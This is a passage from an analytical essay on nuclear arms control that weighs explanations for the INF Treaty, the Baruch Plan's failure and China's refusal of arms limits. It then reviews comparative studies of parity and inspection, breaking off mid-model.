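In a report published by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), Cooper argues that the American missiles reversed the advantage Moscow had gained from the SS-20. The United States could now strike important Soviet targets from Europe at short notice, while the SS-20 could not reach the United States. Eliminating the missiles on both sides would remove this new danger to Moscow. American officials who worked on the talks told Cooper much the same, and one called the deployments "absolutely essential". They knew American policy well, but they could only infer why Moscow had changed its position, and this explanation gave their own work much of the credit.

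Soviet sources support part of the argument. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, quote Gorbachev calling the Pershing IIs "a gun pressed to our temple". Soviet leaders feared that these missiles could destroy the government in Moscow before it could respond. American specialists thought the missiles lacked the range and accuracy to do this, but Gorbachev did not believe them. The Soviet military worked hard to ensure that Moscow's missile defences could intercept the Pershing II.

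The deployment did not put NATO ahead, since even all 572 planned warheads would have been fewer than half the number on the SS-20s. But it gave Moscow something to gain from eliminating the missiles on both sides. In 1981 the Soviet Union would have been giving up a monopoly in return for a promise not to deploy. By 1987 it could get rid of NATO missiles that frightened its leaders.

### What Gorbachev changed

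Woolf mainly objects that the same missiles had first ended the talks. Before Gorbachev, the Soviet Union responded to the deployment by leaving the talks and adding SS-20s, so she doubts that the deployment would have been enough without a change of leader. Cooper replies that in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took over, Moscow agreed to return. He also suggests that the cost of the arms race may have helped bring Gorbachev to power.

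The Soviet return to talks is weak evidence for either side. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, finds that the Soviet Union came back with much the same positions it had held in 1983, and only after Washington had agreed to discuss space weapons. By then the Soviet boycott had failed to stop the missile deployment and had little purpose left. Moscow had not yet accepted anything close to eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

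Soviet terms changed under Gorbachev, though the military had begun to reconsider nuclear war years earlier. Soviet war plans called for armies to advance 150 kilometres a day across Europe. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, studies for the General Staff in 1968 and 1972 found that troops on a nuclear battlefield could not advance even 50 kilometres a day, and that radiation would kill most of them. By the mid-1970s planners had concluded that a nuclear war in Europe would cancel the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. In 1985 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had his experts draft a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons in stages, starting with intermediate-range missiles in Europe. He expected the United States to refuse. If it accepted, the Soviet Union would keep its conventional advantage and no longer face American Pershing II missiles.

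The Politburo's discussion on 26 February 1987 supports both explanations. In the record, which the National Security Archive published as *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, Yegor Ligachev argued that cutting medium-range missiles would not weaken Soviet defences and would win over public opinion. The defence minister, Marshal Sokolov, reminded his colleagues of the British and French missiles. Gorbachev answered that a war with Britain or France was impossible and that removing the Soviet missiles "would change absolutely nothing here". But he also wanted the Pershings out of Western Europe. He was prepared to give up a large lead because he thought it was worth little and because he would get something he valued in return.

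Gorbachev's concession in April is harder to explain by the American deployment. Shultz wanted the treaty to include the Oka, a new Soviet missile tested to a range of only 400 kilometres, and warned that the United States would otherwise have to deploy similar missiles in Europe. Gorbachev agreed while Akhromeyev was out of the room. Sokolov called the decision a "state crime". He lost his job in May, after a West German amateur pilot landed a small plane beside Red Square and gave Gorbachev a reason to dismiss opponents of the treaty. The Soviet Union eventually destroyed 239 Okas. Internal papers show that a modified version could fly up to 600 kilometres, so the concession was less generous than Soviet officers claimed. Still, Gorbachev yielded when the United States had only threatened to deploy new missiles, whereas his predecessors had walked out of talks over missiles it had actually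 deployed.

The deployment was probably necessary for a treaty of this kind, since without it the United States would have had few comparable missiles to give up, but it was not sufficient. Public protest in Western Europe and the decline of the Soviet economy may also have contributed, and it is impossible to tell from one case how much each factor mattered. It is also unclear whether Washington expected its plan to work. Some officials suspected that Richard Perle, the Pentagon hawk behind the worldwide version of the zero option, wanted a proposal that Moscow would reject. Others remembered that Japan had objected to a deal that would simply move SS-20s from Europe to Asia.

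### Whether missile-defence research moved Moscow

Some people give more credit to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), announced in March 1983. Yonas, its first chief scientist, writes in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that he believes it played some role in ending the Cold War. Podvig tests this kind of claim against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's leadership on the defence industry.

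The papers suggest that SDI did not bring the Soviet Union back to the talks. Soviet military and industrial planners did not specifically consider its effects until about 1985, after the two sides had agreed to resume talks. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of lasers and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry nevertheless used SDI to win support for its own projects. In July 1985 the leadership approved a large research programme on missile defences and space weapons, although many of the projects were older than SDI and most remained on paper.

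At Reykjavik, Soviet concern about SDI stood in the way of a treaty. Gorbachev offered deep cuts in long-range forces and a settlement on intermediate-range missiles, but only if the United States confined SDI research to the laboratory. Reagan refused. In the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, he complained that the Soviet package focused on "killing" SDI.

Two days after the summit, the Politburo asked for faster work on ways to defeat a space-based defence. Soviet engineers proposed missile engines that would burn out sooner, so interceptors would have less time to hit a rising missile. They also proposed rotating the missiles to reduce heating from a laser, adding decoys, and attacking the defence's satellites. Most of these measures were fairly cheap and used proven technology. Podvig thinks they gave Soviet leaders the confidence to negotiate reductions.

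Savranskaya and Blanton also find that Soviet fear of SDI had faded by early 1987, partly because prominent Soviet scientists doubted that it would work. Some fear remained at the February meeting, where Gorbachev said, "We need SS-20s to delay the deployment of SDI". But at the end of the meeting he decided to separate the intermediate-range missiles from the rest of the package. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev had argued the day before that a quick INF treaty was the only way to get a larger agreement on long-range weapons before Reagan left office.

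This sequence is hard to reconcile with the idea that SDI forced the Soviet Union to sign. Moscow insisted on limits to SDI while it was worried about the programme, and signed without them once it was less worried. The argument for an indirect effect is stronger. The Soviet defence ministry had accepted something close to zero at Reykjavik only because the package also limited SDI, and Gorbachev later dropped that condition but kept the concession. SDI may therefore have helped produce the Soviet offer, even though it then delayed the treaty by four months.

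### The argument over a new build-up

Cooper wants the United States to use the dual-track approach again, this time with Russia and China. He thinks neither will accept limits while it expects to gain from building more weapons, so the United States should build enough to convince both that a race would end in stalemate. His proposals include putting another 25 to 50 nuclear weapons on existing long-range missiles, studying a new heavy ICBM and continuing work on a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile. At the same time, Washington would offer a three-way treaty with equal limits at or below current American levels. Cooper calls the Cold War evidence circumstantial, but he sees too many coincidences to dismiss, including Safeguard and START.

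In her 2020 article in *Arms Control Today*, Woolf argues against an official version of this view. Marshall Billingslea, then President Trump's arms control envoy, had said that "we know how to spend the adversary into oblivion". Woolf objects that people who make this argument start with a successful treaty and look back for the spending that preceded it. She adds that they overlook a weaker state's other choices, such as building more weapons instead of negotiating.

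START is a useful test because the American build-up was so large. Defence spending rose by 34 percent between 1981 and 1986, but the talks made no progress in that period. The treaty took nine years, and Woolf thinks the new American weapons may even have slowed it down, since negotiators had to agree on how to limit and count each one. Cooper stresses that both sides ended up making deep cuts, and that the United States curtailed production of its MX missile and cancelled a smaller mobile one. Woolf replies that START did not restrain the MX, and that she knows of no evidence that Reagan planned to cancel it. She accepts that the United States negotiated START II, a follow-up treaty of 1993, from a position of strength. But the Soviet Union had collapsed by then, so the agreement is better evidence of Russian weakness than of the effect of an American build-up.

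The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group that favours stronger nuclear forces, is much less hopeful than Cooper about treaties. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues that rivals build weapons to pursue their own political aims and do not stop when the United States shows restraint. At the symposium the institute published as *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026), David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, put the odds of a worthwhile agreement today at "slim to nonexistent". Robert Joseph, who took part in the 1987 summit, complained that American negotiators often waste their leverage. In his account, Akhromeyev responded to an American opening offer by closing his folder and saying it was not enough, and the American negotiator promised to see whether he could concede more.

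Dodge and Woolf disagree about much else, but both think political change matters more to a treaty than the weapons built beforehand. Dodge holds that hostile states have to reconcile before arms control can succeed. If Dodge is right, a build-up might still be worth paying for as a defence, but it would be a poor way to get a hostile rival to accept limits.

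## When the weaker side refuses: the Soviet Union in 1946 and China since 2019

A state that is behind can refuse limits outright or answer a proposal with terms its rival is almost certain to reject. The Soviet Union did this in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. China has turned down talks on nuclear limits since 2019, while its arsenal has grown from about a twentieth of the American total to about an eighth.

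### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, published a plan for international control of atomic energy. Its advisers, among them the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspectors alone could police atomic plants run by governments, because the same materials can be used in both power stations and bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the mines and the dangerous plants. Any country caught running such a plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever reason it gave.

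President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present a version of the scheme to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto them. His plan had a fixed order:

1. Governments would agree on a treaty that set up the authority, renounced the bomb and laid down the punishments.
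2. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and send inspectors into every country.
3. It would take control of the mines and plants that could supply a bomb.
4. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its remaining secrets.

Baruch gave no date for the last step. Andrei Gromyko, then the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. Governments would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons, then destroy all existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. Within six months, each would pass laws to punish its own violators. A committee would work out international controls, and the veto would stay.

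The order mattered because either plan could break down halfway. If Baruch's failed after the surveys, the United States would still have its bombs and a map of Soviet uranium, and the Soviet Union would have lost time on its own programme. If Gromyko's failed after three months, the United States would have scrapped the bombs it relied on to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe, without knowing whether Soviet scientists were building their own.

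The risks were still not equal. Baruch's plan would have ended with no bombs on either side, but until then it would in effect have frozen the United States at nine bombs (its total at the end of 1946) and the Soviet Union at none. Some of the gap in experience would have lasted even after the bombs were gone. Under either plan, American engineers could have rebuilt a small arsenal fairly quickly because they had built one before, while the Soviet Union would have stopped before it learned how.

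The commission approved the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union blocked it in the Security Council in June 1948.

### Why Moscow would not stop at zero

Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. On 21 June 1946, a week after Baruch's speech, the Soviet government told its designers to have a bomb ready for testing by the start of 1948. The first Soviet reactor began operating in Moscow on 25 December, five days before the commission's vote. Spies in the American project, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had already supplied the design of the plutonium bomb.

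The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The test was 20 months behind the Soviet schedule, but American intelligence analysts had forecast in October 1946 that it would come even later, between 1950 and 1953.

In the bargaining model, the United States held all 100 points in 1946. A freeze would have left the Soviet Union with nothing, so it should have refused as long as it expected racing to win it a share worth more than the cost. That cost was enormous for a country with ruined cities and, in the winter of 1946-47, a famine. But the first few bombs were worth far more than their share of the total. The Soviet Union had ended the American monopoly by the end of 1949, when it had one or two bombs and the United States had about 170.

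Inspection would have added to the Soviet loss. Foreign surveyors would have learned how little high-grade uranium the country had and where it was building its plants. American war planners had poor maps of the Soviet interior and would have learned from the surveyors' reports where to send their bombers. Admitting inspectors before the United States disarmed was therefore dangerous for Moscow even if the inspectors were honest.

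Some historians doubt that either government meant to agree. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither was willing to take the risks the other demanded, and David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) presents Stalin as determined to have his own bomb. Some evidence also suggests that the Americans were reluctant. In July 1946 Truman told Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. The navy exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini atoll that month, and in August Congress restricted the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain. Acheson thought Baruch's attack on the veto was unnecessary and likely to sink the plan.

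Not all of this shows bad faith. A government that sincerely wanted control might still keep testing in case the talks failed. Gromyko's offer is also hard to interpret, because the Soviet leadership would have proposed destroying the American bombs first whether it wanted a ban or only wanted to embarrass Washington. The record does suggest that there was no bargaining range, since the Americans would not disarm before they had inspection and the Soviet Union would not stop its programme while the Americans were still armed. Better faith on both sides would not have closed that gap, though a different order of steps might have narrowed it.

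### China's refusal in 2019 and 2020

China's first refusal came in 2019, when it rejected requests to join the INF missile treaty as a third party and so save it from ending. NZCGS's *International Asymmetry in Global Arms Control*, an October 2020 essay, estimates that about 95 percent of China's missiles had ranges that the treaty banned. The United States had destroyed its own land-based missiles of this kind decades earlier. China led in this class of weapon, and joining would have meant giving up almost its whole missile force in return for an American promise not to build such missiles again.

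China had far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States or Russia. After the INF Treaty ended in August 2019, President Trump said he wanted China included in any new nuclear pact with Russia. Geng Shuang, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, rejected three-way talks in January 2020 and accused the United States of using China to avoid its own duty to disarm. That May, Trump's envoy Marshall Billingslea showed interest in an agreement covering every Chinese, Russian and American warhead, including those in storage. Verifying such an agreement would have required very intrusive inspections.

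Fu Cong, who headed arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said China would take part the next day if the Americans were ready to "come down to the Chinese level". He added that he knew they would not. Taken literally, his condition would have required the United States to scrap about 5,480 of its 5,800 warheads, or 94 percent.

| Estimated warheads | 2020 | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
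| China | 320 | about 620 (November 2026) |
| United States | 5,800 | 5,177 (January 2025) |
| Russia | 6,375 | 5,459 (January 2025) |

The 2020 figures are from NZCGS. The latest Chinese figure is from a Newsweek analysis, *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* (Feng, 2026), and the latest American and Russian figures are from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The American and Russian totals include retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. Without those, the United States had about 3,700 and Russia about 4,300, so China now has roughly a sixth as many usable warheads as the United States.

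According to NZCGS, this imbalance can be resolved only if China accepts much lower numbers than the other two countries or they allow it to reach parity. The SALT negotiators found another solution in 1972, when each government could consider itself equal by counting different weapons. That would be harder with China, whose main advantage is in the regional missiles it refused to discuss in 2019.

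### Talks that stopped and a treaty that ended

American and Chinese officials met to discuss arms control in November 2023, the first such talks in nearly five years. China suspended them in 2024 after the United States sold more weapons to Taiwan. According to Feng, a Chinese official said Washington had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for continuing the talks.

In November 2025 the Chinese government published its first general white paper on arms control in 20 years. In it, the government restated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first and its policy of keeping its nuclear forces at the minimum that national security requires. It called on the countries with the largest arsenals to make deep cuts, and put off talks involving the other nuclear powers until conditions were right. It did not disclose how many warheads China has or how many it considers the minimum.

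Three months later, in February 2026, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in early 2023, though it said it would stay within the limits.

In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits after it expired, while the two sides worked on a replacement. Trump turned him down (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026), and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called for a "new era" of arms control that included China. This moved Washington further from China's terms. Beijing wanted the United States and Russia to cut their arsenals first, and now no treaty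 even capped them.

The Americans wanted to include China because they were facing two rivals. If all three countries accepted the same ceiling, Russia and China could together have twice as many weapons as the United States. Cooper favours equal three-way limits but worries that Russia and China could together dominate the nuclear balance. Britain's old rule of matching the next two navies combined came from a similar fear. But an American force large enough to match both rivals would leave China permanently behind, which is what Chinese officials say they object to.

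### What the two governments said in 2026

The United States and China resumed talks during the year, though not formal negotiations. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes quiet discussions about China's growing arsenal and an American charge that China carried out a nuclear explosion equal to ten tons of explosive in June 2020. On 6 October CNN reported that the two countries were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. According to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), CNN's source said that China had raised the idea first, and the discussion had covered American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. Three days later senior Chinese officials denied proposing any such visits.

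Even if CNN was right, the visits would not have limited either country's weapons. According to Sputnik's summary of the story, *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), China still firmly refused any discussion that might restrict its build-up. On 16 October Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, repeated the official position in remarks reprinted in Eastmoney's *特朗普称美国正与俄罗斯、中国就无核化进行对话 外交部回应* (2026). She said that China's forces were not remotely on the scale of the American and Russian ones, and that asking it to join disarmament talks "at the present stage" was unfair, unreasonable and unworkable.

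Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. They agreed to hold "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), but set no limits and no timetable for discussing them. Xi called for the complete destruction of nuclear weapons "over time" and for better crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026).

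Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi did not repeat the condition that the United States and Russia must cut first. This may mean that China is slightly more open to limits, or just that Xi was being tactful as host. Trump's remarks suggest that the condition still stands. He told Fox News that China would agree to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" for him.

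If Trump reported this accurately, China has lowered its demands considerably since Fu Cong's remark and is asking for a smaller gap instead of parity. A cut of 2,000 from the 3,700 usable American warheads would leave 1,700, still almost three times China's total. But the account is secondhand, no Chinese official has confirmed it, and Trump was careless with numbers (in the same interview he said China had 400 to 500 warheads). After the summit he told Reuters that Xi agreed with him on the concept of limiting nuclear weapons but that a deal would be hard to reach, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump*.

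### Waiting for parity or opposed to limits at any level

One explanation of China's behaviour is that it is waiting to negotiate from a stronger position, as Moscow did in the 1960s. Cooper takes roughly this view and expects China to be stubborn because it regards its weakness as temporary. Another is that Chinese leaders dislike limits and inspection whatever the numbers, and use the size of their arsenal as an excuse. Both explanations fit a refusal at either 320 or 620 warheads, so only China's behaviour as its arsenal grows further could show which is right.

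If China is waiting to build up its arsenal before it accepts limits, we should expect its terms to soften over the next decade. It would first discuss subjects that don't restrict its buildup, such as crisis hotlines, then discuss numbers, and slow construction shortly before signing. If China objects to limits whatever the size of its arsenal, we should expect it to still refuse at 1,000 or 1,500 warheads, perhaps citing new reasons such as American missile defences or Taiwan. It would also reject an equal ceiling that left it room to grow.

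The wait for talks with China could be long. The US Defense Department's latest estimate is that China will probably pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. To do that, it would have to add more than 90 a year, about twice its average since 2020. Even 1,000 warheads would be only 27 percent of the usable American stockpile. Moscow agreed to talks in 1968 with roughly half as many launchers as the United States. If China kept adding about 90 warheads a year, it would reach half the American stockpile around 2040 and would not reach equality until around 2060.

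China would reach parity much sooner if only deployed warheads were counted. New START capped these at 1,550 each for the United States and Russia, and Cooper thinks China may be heading for rough parity in deployed forces within about a decade. Chinese leaders who want to be treated as equals might accept that measure. American negotiators might prefer it too, if the alternative was to let China match the warheads the United States keeps in storage as well.

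China's history counts against the idea that it is only waiting for the larger powers to cut their arsenals. In 1982 it offered to join in disarmament once the two superpowers had stopped testing and building nuclear weapons and had cut their arsenals by half. Washington and Moscow later cut theirs by much more than half, but by then Beijing had replaced the figure with a vaguer demand for drastic reductions. Because Beijing changed its condition as the other side came closer to meeting it, the condition looks like an excuse. But even after those cuts, the American and Russian arsenals were many times the size of China's.

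China does not reject inspection or numerical limits on principle. It belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which foreign inspectors visit its chemical plants. In 1997 it signed an agreement with Russia and three Central Asian neighbours that set equal ceilings on troops near their shared borders and allowed inspections. Neither agreement covered its nuclear forces, about which it has been much more secretive. In March 2026 it did show foreign diplomats a nuclear plant in Chongqing, as Guancha's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026) notes, but the plant was retired.

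Feng suggests a third possibility, that Beijing gains concessions on other matters by offering to meet and threatening to walk out. A $14 billion arms package for Taiwan was still awaiting Trump's approval in November 2026, almost a year after Congress had first cleared it. Feng's explanation fits the 2024 suspension well. But Kosygin also tied arms talks to Vietnam and the Middle East while Soviet factories were catching up, and he eventually negotiated. Linking talks to other disputes is an easy way for a rising power to delay, so it is weak evidence of what China will do later.

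The evidence so far suggests somewhat more strongly that China is waiting for parity than that it objects permanently, mainly because it has accepted inspection elsewhere and keeps citing the size of its forces to explain its refusal. But this is weak evidence that China will sign anything at parity, since Xi and his successors could decide that they like having more weapons.

### How far the two refusals match

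In both cases a quick agreement would have preserved the leader's advantage. The Arms Control Association wants all five long-established nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces as a first step. With today's usable stockpiles, a freeze would leave the United States with 86 percent of the American and Chinese total. If China expects to reach 1,000 warheads by 2030, it expects the American share to fall to 79 percent. In the model, China should accept the freeze only if it would give up seven percentage points of the total to avoid the race, and nothing in its behaviour suggests that it wants to avoid the race that much.

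Both followers also asked the leader to move first. Gromyko wanted the bombs destroyed before anyone set up controls, and Chinese officials want deep American and Russian cuts before they negotiate. In each case the demand protected a weapons programme that was catching up with the American one. But China is under less pressure than Stalin was, because it can already retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946, so it needed one more urgently, but it also had more to gain from a ban that really disarmed the Americans.

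Secrecy is the closest parallel between the two cases, and it may also change the most as China's arsenal grows. A small force survives partly because its enemy cannot find it. In a hypothetical case where inspection helped an attacker destroy 90 percent of a country's missiles, a country with 100 would have ten left to fire back, and one with 1,000 would have 100. Openness is therefore less dangerous for a country with a larger force. China has already lost some of its secrecy, since researchers found about 300 new missile silos in commercial satellite photographs in 2021. Its warheads and mobile missiles are still much harder to count.

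So a Chinese refusal to admit inspectors today would not prove that China will always refuse. Washington could learn more by testing inspection and limits separately. It could offer an equal ceiling well above China's present force, like the one Ford and Brezhnev agreed on at Vladivostok, first with inspectors and then with satellite verification alone. If China rejected only the version with inspectors, secrecy would be the obstacle. If it rejected both, it would be harder to believe that China was only waiting to catch up. As of December 2026, the two governments had not opened any negotiations where this could be tried.

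## What studies of many rivalries find

Several possible causes of an arms treaty tend to occur together. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in launchers, but it was also quarrelling with China, and satellites had made silos easy to count. Comparing many rivalries should help to separate these causes, because some rivals have had equal forces without agreeing to limits, and others have signed treaties while their forces were very unequal. Researchers who have made such comparisons disagree, partly because they measure equality in different ways.

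### Nuclear rivals since 1949

Bonin (2016), in *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind*, asked when nuclear-armed rivals agree to restrain their arsenals. He took seven pairs of rivals and divided each pair's history at changes of leader. That gave him 37 periods between 1949 and 2010, such as Nixon with Brezhnev or Reagan with Gorbachev. He scored each period from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.2, on these measures:

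- Nuclear balance is the smaller arsenal divided by the larger, averaged over the period. He counted long-range missiles and bombers for pairs that included the United States, and warheads for neighbours such as India and Pakistan.
- Conventional balance is a similar ratio, based on an index of population, industry, troops and military spending.
- Hostility depends on the worst military dispute in each year, as a weighted average over ten years.
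- Doctrine has two scores, which Bonin assigned from documents and secondary sources. They rate how alike the rivals' policies were on using nuclear weapons first, and how alike they were in the flexibility of their nuclear plans.
- Arms control scores 1 for cuts in nuclear weapons, 0.8 for limits and 0.6 for smaller measures that restrain weapons or make them more visible. Hotlines and symbolic gestures score less.

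Fuzzy-set analysis scores how fully each case has a condition, instead of recording a plain yes or no. A condition is sufficient if cases that have it nearly always have the outcome too, and necessary if cases with the outcome nearly always have the condition.

If any score of 0.6 or more counts as a yes, Bonin's 37 periods divide as follows.

| Nuclear forces | Arms control | No arms control |
|---|---|---|
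| Roughly level | 14 | 1 |
| Unequal | 2 | 20 |

Khrushchev made the two agreements between unequal forces, the first with Eisenhower and the second with Kennedy. Bonin considers both modest, and the first, a pause in nuclear testing, collapsed.

No single condition reached Bonin's threshold of 0.9 for being necessary for arms control. Nuclear balance came closest, at 0.83, and it passed his lower threshold of 0.75 for being sufficient, with 0.85. The lack of a balance also passed as necessary for having no arms control (0.91), which is much the same as finding that balance is sufficient for arms control. Yet Bonin concludes that parity is "often necessary, though not sufficient", the reverse of what his thresholds imply. His conclusion makes more sense for serious treaties. All nine periods that score 0.8 or more, for limits or cuts, had roughly equal nuclear forces, but so did six other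 periods that produced nothing as ambitious.

Combinations of conditions predicted nuclear arms control better than single conditions did. Every period with both nuclear and conventional balance and partly similar doctrines had arms control, including the periods of the INF Treaty and START. Hostility had no simple effect. Low hostility helped Washington and Moscow keep cutting their arsenals after the Cold War, when Russia's conventional forces had shrunk, but China and Russia had calm relations and no nuclear arms control. Bonin suspects that rivals who see little risk of war may not bother to negotiate limits.

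The table is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 20 periods with neither a balance nor arms control, 18 have China as one of the rivals. The 15 periods with a balance come from only two rivalries, 11 from Washington and Moscow and four from India and Pakistan. The pattern might therefore reflect either parity or just China's dislike of nuclear talks. The periods are also not independent of one another, because Bonin gives leaders credit for keeping an earlier treaty. The Reagan years before Gorbachev count as a success because both governments were still observing the SALT limits, although the Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks in 1983.

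His measure of balance also covers the wrong weapons for at least one important treaty. The 1987 INF Treaty appears as a deal between equals because the United States and the Soviet Union were close in long-range missiles and bombers, but the Soviet Union had a large lead in the missiles that the treaty banned.

LaMar (2017), in *The Importance of Power Balance in Nuclear Arms Negotiations*, defended a different view by comparing the same treaty with the Cuban missile crisis. LaMar asked whether equal or unequal power makes a bargain more likely, and favoured the theory that unequal power does, after modifying it to account for nuclear weapons so that it could also explain bargains between equals. But a theory that fits both equal and unequal cases is hard to prove wrong, and both of these cases ended in a bargain. The Cuban crisis was also a dispute over where the superpowers could put missiles,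 not how many they could have.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Bonin scores their nuclear balance at 0.8 or 1.0 in every period since. They also had economic and diplomatic reasons to stop racing. But by the time he wrote, they had agreed only on some confidence-building measures and informal restraint in testing and deployment, and both were still enlarging and improving their arsenals. Their arms control score fell from 0.8 in 1998-99 to 0.4 in 2008-10, when their warhead numbers were at about the most equal level on his scale. The 0.8 seems generous, since he gives Nixon and Brezhnev the same score for SALT.

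Equal numbers of warheads would not make India and Pakistan equal overall, because India's conventional strength is several times Pakistan's. Pakistan relies on nuclear weapons partly to make up for this, so equal limits on warheads would restrict the one kind of force in which it can keep up. India also has to consider China, which has had more warheads. A limit that suited India against Pakistan could leave it further behind China. India's and Pakistan's policies on using nuclear weapons first also differ completely on Bonin's scale.

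Weisiger thinks a nuclear crisis in South Asia would give governments a reason to seek arms limits, but that inspection would be difficult because it is harder to monitor small forces without compromising security.

The smaller agreements may depend on timing. Egel and Vaynman note that some were reached during periods of relative calm, whereas Bonin associates them with high hostility. Both could be right, because Bonin's ten-year average of hostility stays high after the fighting stops. The case of India and Pakistan is good evidence that nuclear parity is not enough for a treaty. It is weaker evidence against parity in general, because the two countries have never been equal in everything that matters to them.

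### When the stronger side gives something up

In a chapter of *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, Lippert (2025) and Jordan Becker asked when the stronger side accepts a loss of relative military power. They examined 29 European agreements, mostly about conventional forces, from the end of the First World War to 2015. The existing balance survived in 22 of them. In the other seven, the stronger side lost some of its advantage, and in three of those it accepted parity. No agreement put the weaker side ahead.

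They expected a shortage of money to matter most. For each agreement, they also scored whether the stronger side saw the existing balance as dangerously unstable and whether it thought the wider political order was stable, so the results can be counted.

| Condition for the stronger side | Lost relative power when present | Lost relative power when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Short of money | 5 of 9 | 2 of 20 |
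| Saw the balance as dangerous | 5 of 5 | 2 of 24 |
| Saw the wider order as stable | 4 of 21 | 3 of 8 |

Money does seem to matter, but by this count a sense of danger matters more. The five agreements in the second row are the Washington Naval Treaty, the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935, the INF Treaty, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe that ended the Cold War confrontation there, and the Belfast Agreement of 1998. In 1935 Britain let Germany's fleet grow from 14 to 35 percent of British tonnage, although by Lippert's scoring Britain was not short of money.

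This is the best support in these studies for the idea that leaders accept limits out of fear. But Lippert's idea of a dangerous balance is broad, covering both the risk of a surprise attack and an arms race in which the weaker side tries to close the gap. He and Becker also relied on statements and histories to judge how dangerous the balance looked, and they already knew how each case ended. A government that gives up part of its lead has good reason to say that the old balance was dangerous.

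The full theory, which combines all three conditions, was right about 23 of the 29 agreements. Someone who guessed "no change" every time would have been right about 22. Many of the agreements are also poor guides to an arms race, because they are ceasefires, agreements to demilitarise islands, or terms that victors imposed after a world war.

### What weaker states want

A weaker state has reasons both to want and to fear arms limits, because they would restrain its rival but also itself. Risse (2024) noted in *External threats and state support for arms control* that earlier evidence on whether threats turn states against arms control came from a small set of cases. For his dissertation, *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control* (Risse, 2022), he read 1,178 United Nations General Assembly resolutions on arms control from after the Cold War. He coded whether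 each would strengthen or weaken arms control so that he could score every country's votes.

On average, having a rival made no clear difference to a state's support for arms control, which Risse attributes to the two motives cancelling out. But weaker states with a major power as a rival were slightly less supportive, casting a less favourable vote on about two resolutions in every 100. (Risse counts the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and Japan as major powers.) Major powers with weaker rivals were more supportive than other major powers, and a rivalry between two major powers had no significant effect.

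*Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control* (Risse 2025) attributes this to major powers' influence over the terms. They can avoid limits on their own weapons while pressing for tighter ones on their rivals, so a weaker state expects a bad deal. That fits the Cold War pattern in which the leader proposed to freeze the balance and the follower objected. But a UN vote has few consequences for the government casting it, and usually concerns a general rule, not a bargain with its own rival. Votes are therefore some evidence of a state's attitude to arms control, but weak evidence of what it would sign if the alternative were an expensive race.

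*Negotiation from weakness*, an older dissertation from the University of California, examines how a weaker state can do well in negotiations. It treats the United States as the stronger side in the arms talks of 1962-72 and concludes that the Soviet Union used tactics suited to its weakness, which reversed the perceived balance by 1972. The Soviet missile build-up is a simpler explanation for the reversal, and Moscow's best tactic may have been to delay while the build-up continued.

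### Why inspection can prevent a deal at any balance

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman offer an explanation that does not depend on parity. They argue that a state could remove its rival's fear that it will cheat by opening its territory to inspectors, but inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

Their model has two states. One, B, might build a weapon in secret, while the other, A, watches. A treaty saves both sides the cost of a race, and A can use up to the whole of that saving, *S*, to reward B for complying. If B cheats, it pays a cost *k* and has a chance *q* of getting the weapon within the year, for a gain of *G*. If the attempt fails, A has a chance *d* of noticing it. Leaving out the model's discount for future years, B can be trusted to comply if

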